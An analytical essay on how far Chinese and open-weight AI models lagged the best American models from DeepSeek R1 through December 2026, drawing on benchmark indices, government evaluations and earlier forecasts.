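The pause is only weak support for Heim and Huang's prediction, since any start-up can run out of servers when its product becomes popular. They themselves noted that surges in use had disrupted services at companies with far more computing power than DeepSeek. Kimi K3's speed is also weak evidence about Chinese companies in general, since Zhipu's GLM-5.2, a weaker model, was more than twice as fast as the American models.

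Falling costs erode a lead in quality, because followers can then afford to build a model as good as the previous best. A lead in capacity remains, because if every chip does twice as much work, a company with ten times as many chips can still serve ten times as many users.

Computing capacity was also getting scarcer relative to use. Taboga estimates that customers of the OpenRouter marketplace used 58 trillion tokens a week in July 2026, more than 100 times as many as when R1 came out. In early 2025, DeepSeek handled about 776 billion tokens a day on roughly 1,800 H800 chips. At that rate, serving OpenRouter's traffic alone would take more than 19,000 H800s, nearly all the computing capacity DeepSeek has according to the minutes.

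Publishing a model's weights partly gets around a chip shortage. If Moonshot runs out of chips, an American cloud company can still serve Moonshot's open-weight models. Closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 64% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, so a shortage of chips in China has not kept people from using other developers' models. But the company that runs the chips collects the payment, and DeepSeek earns nothing when customers run its models on their own machines.

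A lead in computing capacity can also become a lead in model quality, because developers run their models heavily during reinforcement learning and use them to write training data for later models. Liang told investors that the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model was to speed up the company's own research. A company with more chips can run more copies of its model for such research.

The kind of lead that matters to a government depends on what it wants to do with AI. Heim and Huang gave mass surveillance as an example of a use that chip controls could make difficult, because it needs a great deal of computing power. They expected controls to have less effect on uses that need only one person running one copy of a model.

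## How the forecasts of January 2025 compare with the gap since

Some claims about R1 were forecasts, and by December 2026 there were almost two years of newer models to check them against.

| Claim | Who made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The American lead has gone | Marcus, among others | The best American models stay ahead |
| New technical leads will last "months or even weeks" | Marcus | A lead lasts a year or more |
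| DeepSeek cannot get from o1's level to o3's as fast as OpenAI did | Brundage | DeepSeek matches o3 within a few months of R1 |
| It will "rapidly cease" to be true that several companies can build good reasoning models | Amodei | Several companies go on building them |
| Followers will need longer to match new capabilities | SemiAnalysis | Lags stay the same or shrink |

Marcus was describing January 2025 when he wrote that the lead had gone. But if he was right, Chinese models should have matched or beaten American ones in the following months.

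### Open against closed, and China against the United States

The size of the gap can depend a lot on whether researchers compare open-weight models with *closed* models, whose developers keep the weights private, or Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI found that between January 2023 and October 2025 the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, but it put Chinese models seven months behind American ones. One reason for the difference is that Meta, an American company, released some of the best open-weight models before R1. In mid-2024 its Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index, so the gap between open and closed models briefly disappeared while China was still behind.

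Lambert noted in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that by early 2026 the open-weight models people compared with the frontier all came from China. The best closed models were American, so the gap between open and closed models had become nearly the same as the gap between Chinese and American models. The two gaps can still differ, because Chinese companies keep some models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, and American companies publish the weights of some of theirs.

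### The average lag on Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI repeated its analysis for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it identified the best open-weight model available and the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The result depends on the word "significantly". Scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI counts a model as having caught up even if it scores slightly lower. In the earlier analysis, for example, DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4 although it scored 125 points to GPT-4's 126. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the average gap for 2026 rises from four months to six.

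The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew. The earlier average had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI averaged over index scores to get it but over days to get the later one.

### Public tests and private ones

Epoch AI also warned that its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models reached a given score 4 to 6 months after the first closed model on public benchmarks, and 8 to 10 months after it on private ones. On both, the delay was shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

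The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar contrast when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) judged it about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

| Test | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
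|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly unseen) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, unseen) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

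CAISI combined its results using a method from exam scoring, in which each model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. On the resulting scale, a model's odds of solving a task triple with every 200 points. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

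CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, and it had already reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. But it chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, ran the model on cloud-based chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

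One explanation for the contrast is that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with the public tests in mind. Another is that the public tests have become too easy. When every model scores above 90% in mathematics, a better model can't score much higher. The unseen tests in the table are also harder, so difficulty may explain part of the difference between public and private results.

CAISI's earlier test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model, also included the original R1, so it shows how much Chinese models had improved in the ten months after R1. On SWE-bench Verified, R1 solved 25.4% of the tasks and K2 Thinking solved 56.2%. DeepSeek had reported 49.2% for R1, but CAISI tends to get lower scores than other testers on this benchmark. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025, solved 66.7%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, K2 Thinking solved 40% and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. In one mathematics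 competition, however, K2 Thinking scored 93.1% and GPT-5 scored 91.8%. METR had found the same pattern in R1, which matched the best American models on short problems with definite answers but fell well short on long practical tasks. CAISI (2025) concluded that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the Chinese frontier.

### Kimi K3, the second scare

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights on 27 July. Axios' headline the next day, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), used almost the same words as Fortune had about DeepSeek. Axios had reasons for the claim. In Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that people see), K3 beat both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model until June, in Arena's general ranking. American officials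 had been relying on estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

K3 scored 57 at release on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Taboga notes that this put it third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Opus 4.8. Only two companies, both American, had a higher-scoring model. Only Fable 5 did better than K3 on a test of long office projects that end in spreadsheets, presentations and memos.

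K3 did not have the low price that had also made R1 surprising. Running the index on K3 cost 57% less than on Fable 5, but 3.8 times as much as on xAI's Grok 4.5, which scored somewhat lower. Any argument that K3 had ended the American lead therefore had to rest on its quality alone.

A week after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published a joint test of K3's hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average. The best American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws to exploit in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most serious kind of attack is to run code of the attacker's choosing on the target. K3 never managed this, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment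 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) calls K3 "significantly below" the leading models, though clearly above Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking.

The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models, whose public versions refuse many such requests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results therefore compare what the models can do, and the gap in what an ordinary customer could get them to do was probably smaller.

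Users can also prefer a model with lower average scores. K3 came out ahead of Fable 5 in SemiAnalysis's own tests of coding, research and office work. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic built around it and partly because developers can train models on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks.

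K3 came closer to the frontier on the broad indices than R1 had, and it was ahead on some tests. But the hacking results make it hard to accept that the American lead had gone, because the gap was large and governments care a great deal about hacking ability.

### The position in autumn 2026

On 23 October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the Intelligence Index. *Aufholjagd* (Schock, 2026) reports that K3 scored 44 on the same version of the index, 11 points lower. K3's July score of 57 can't be compared with these scores because Artificial Analysis changed the tests between July and October.

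K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the October version, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder. He described it as K3 with further post-training, so Moonshot gained the 11 points in about three months without pretraining a new model. K3.1 Pro also cost a third less per token than K3, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, though Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists it as slightly slower than average and very wordy.

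American companies released stronger models in November. By 4 December, six weeks after Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro, the model was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, avoided the problem of changing tests by using a different Artificial Analysis measure, the Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's weights came out.

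| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 days |

On 3 December, K3.1 Pro had 337 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, had 323. Closed models had reached 323 about three months before they reached 337, so among models that anyone can download, China was about three months ahead of the United States.

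A lag on the day of release is the most flattering figure for a follower. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so K3.1 Pro's had gone from 64 days to 93 by the time Raschka wrote. If a follower releases a model with a lag of *L* days and needs *T* days to produce the next one, its average lag over that time is

*L* + *T* ÷ 2.

K3's lag was 95 days, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about 100 days after K3's. Unless another open-weight model overtook K3 between the two releases, the lag over that period averaged about 145 days, or nearly five months. Raschka's estimate of two or three months and Epoch AI's of four are therefore closer than they look.

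The lag is longer in some fields than others. AISI reported in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), GLM-5.2 came closest. On 70 narrow tests it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 had done 4.3 months earlier, but the gap was somewhat longer for attacks that take many steps. In October Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

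Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, and estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). Mozilla promotes open-source software and has an interest in a small gap, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

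| Estimate | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI, in Import AI | Open and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
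| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | December 2026 | 3 months |

### What unreleased models would add

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can use. American companies have stronger models they have not released, and Epoch AI gives this as a second reason its figure may be too low.

Cloutier and colleagues offer a way to judge the size of the effect. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. Suppose a Chinese company matches such a model 95 days after its release, having held its own model back for 30 days. Counted from the end of training, the lag is 95 + 114 − 30 = 179 days, or about six months instead of three. The 30 days are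 hypothetical, since Moonshot has not published its dates. But the correction is the difference between the two companies' delays, so it would turn a lag of months into one of years only if American companies waited much longer than Chinese ones.

Growing delays for safety tests at American companies probably don't explain why open-weight models seemed to be catching up faster. SemiAnalysis answered this objection by comparing GPT-4's delay with the shorter one it assumed for Mythos.

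### How each forecast did

The claim that the US lead had vanished was wrong. On every broad measure from R1's release to December 2026, the best released American models were ahead of the best Chinese ones, usually by two to eight months. The exceptions were in single abilities, such as competition mathematics in late 2025 and front-end coding in July 2026, and China also took the lead in open-weight models. The claim was more plausible in January 2025 than at most other times, because the gap was unusually small when R1 came out. By March 2025, CSIS held the weaker view that the United States could no longer expect to be more than a year or two ahead, which has held up well.

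**Leads would last "months or even weeks".** Marcus's forecast was right, at least for models that customers could use. Chinese companies matched each new level within months, and K3.1 Pro did so in 64 days, or about nine weeks. Marcus also predicted that the race would end in a tie, which had not happened by December 2026.

**DeepSeek took longer than OpenAI to reach o3's level.** OpenAI announced o3 99 days after releasing o1-preview. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, 128 days after the original release, and the update scored 142.2 on the 2026 version of Epoch AI's index, well below o3's 147.3. DeepSeek's V3.2, released that December, scored 146.5, which is within the margin of error of o3's score. Brundage was therefore right about DeepSeek. He had based his forecast on OpenAI's much larger stock of chips, and the result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Other Chinese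 companies may have been faster than DeepSeek. Alibaba released a Qwen3 model in July 2025, three months after o3 went on sale, that scored 145.8, also within the margin of error.

**Amodei predicted that several companies' ability to build good reasoning models would "rapidly cease".** Fifteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark all scored between 155.1 and 156.7 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, higher than GPT-5. On an ordinary reading of his words, Amodei was wrong. He was closer to right if "good" means the very best, because only OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and they were far ahead at hacking. But that took a year and a half, which is hardly rapid in this field.

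SemiAnalysis forecast that followers would need longer to catch up, but its later work counts against this. In that work, Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the reasoning era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1. In the era of agents, which began in late 2025, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

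That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on only three eras and the fall from 8.5 months to six is less than a third. The 8.5-month figure also depends on their choice of tests. The original R1 scored 12.1 points below o1 on those tests, so they counted until the May 2025 update. On Raschka's index, the original R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days, or 4.3 months. If that is the right figure for the reasoning era, catching up has since taken slightly longer rather than half as long.

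Other evidence is also mixed, with lags shortening on Raschka's index and in AISI's hacking tests but lengthening on the 17 benchmarks. CAISI found that Chinese models were roughly eight months behind over the whole period it studied. The safest conclusion is that the lag has stayed at several months, with no clear trend. SemiAnalysis expected it to grow, so its forecast was wrong, though by less than its own later article suggests.

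### Why the result surprised the sceptics

People who thought the reaction to R1 was overdone had expected America's advantage in computing power to show by now. In February 2026, Lambert put the gap at about six months and wrote that open-weight models were staying much closer than he and many other experts would have expected, given how much more the leading American companies could spend on research computing, data and training. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he again called it surprising that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead.

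If training costs fell fourfold a year, DeepSeek, with a twentieth of the leaders' computing power, should have been 26 months behind them. CAISI's estimate, the least favourable to DeepSeek, put V4 Pro only eight months behind. Lambert suggested that performance may rise only with the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase in spending would yield roughly the same modest improvement.

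The sceptics can answer that benchmarks understate the gap. Lambert partly agrees. He thinks Chinese companies focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American ones do, and that closed models are more reliable in ways no benchmark measures well. The private tests support his view, but even those tests show a gap of 8 to 10 months, much less than the difference in computing power would suggest.

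Lambert still expects American companies to pull clearly ahead. His main reason is that developers increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning on real work, and companies whose products people use all day at their jobs have the most of that work to train on. He also predicted that Chinese open-weight companies would begin to run short of money, possibly before the end of 2026, and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later. If he is right, the gap should start to widen during 2027.
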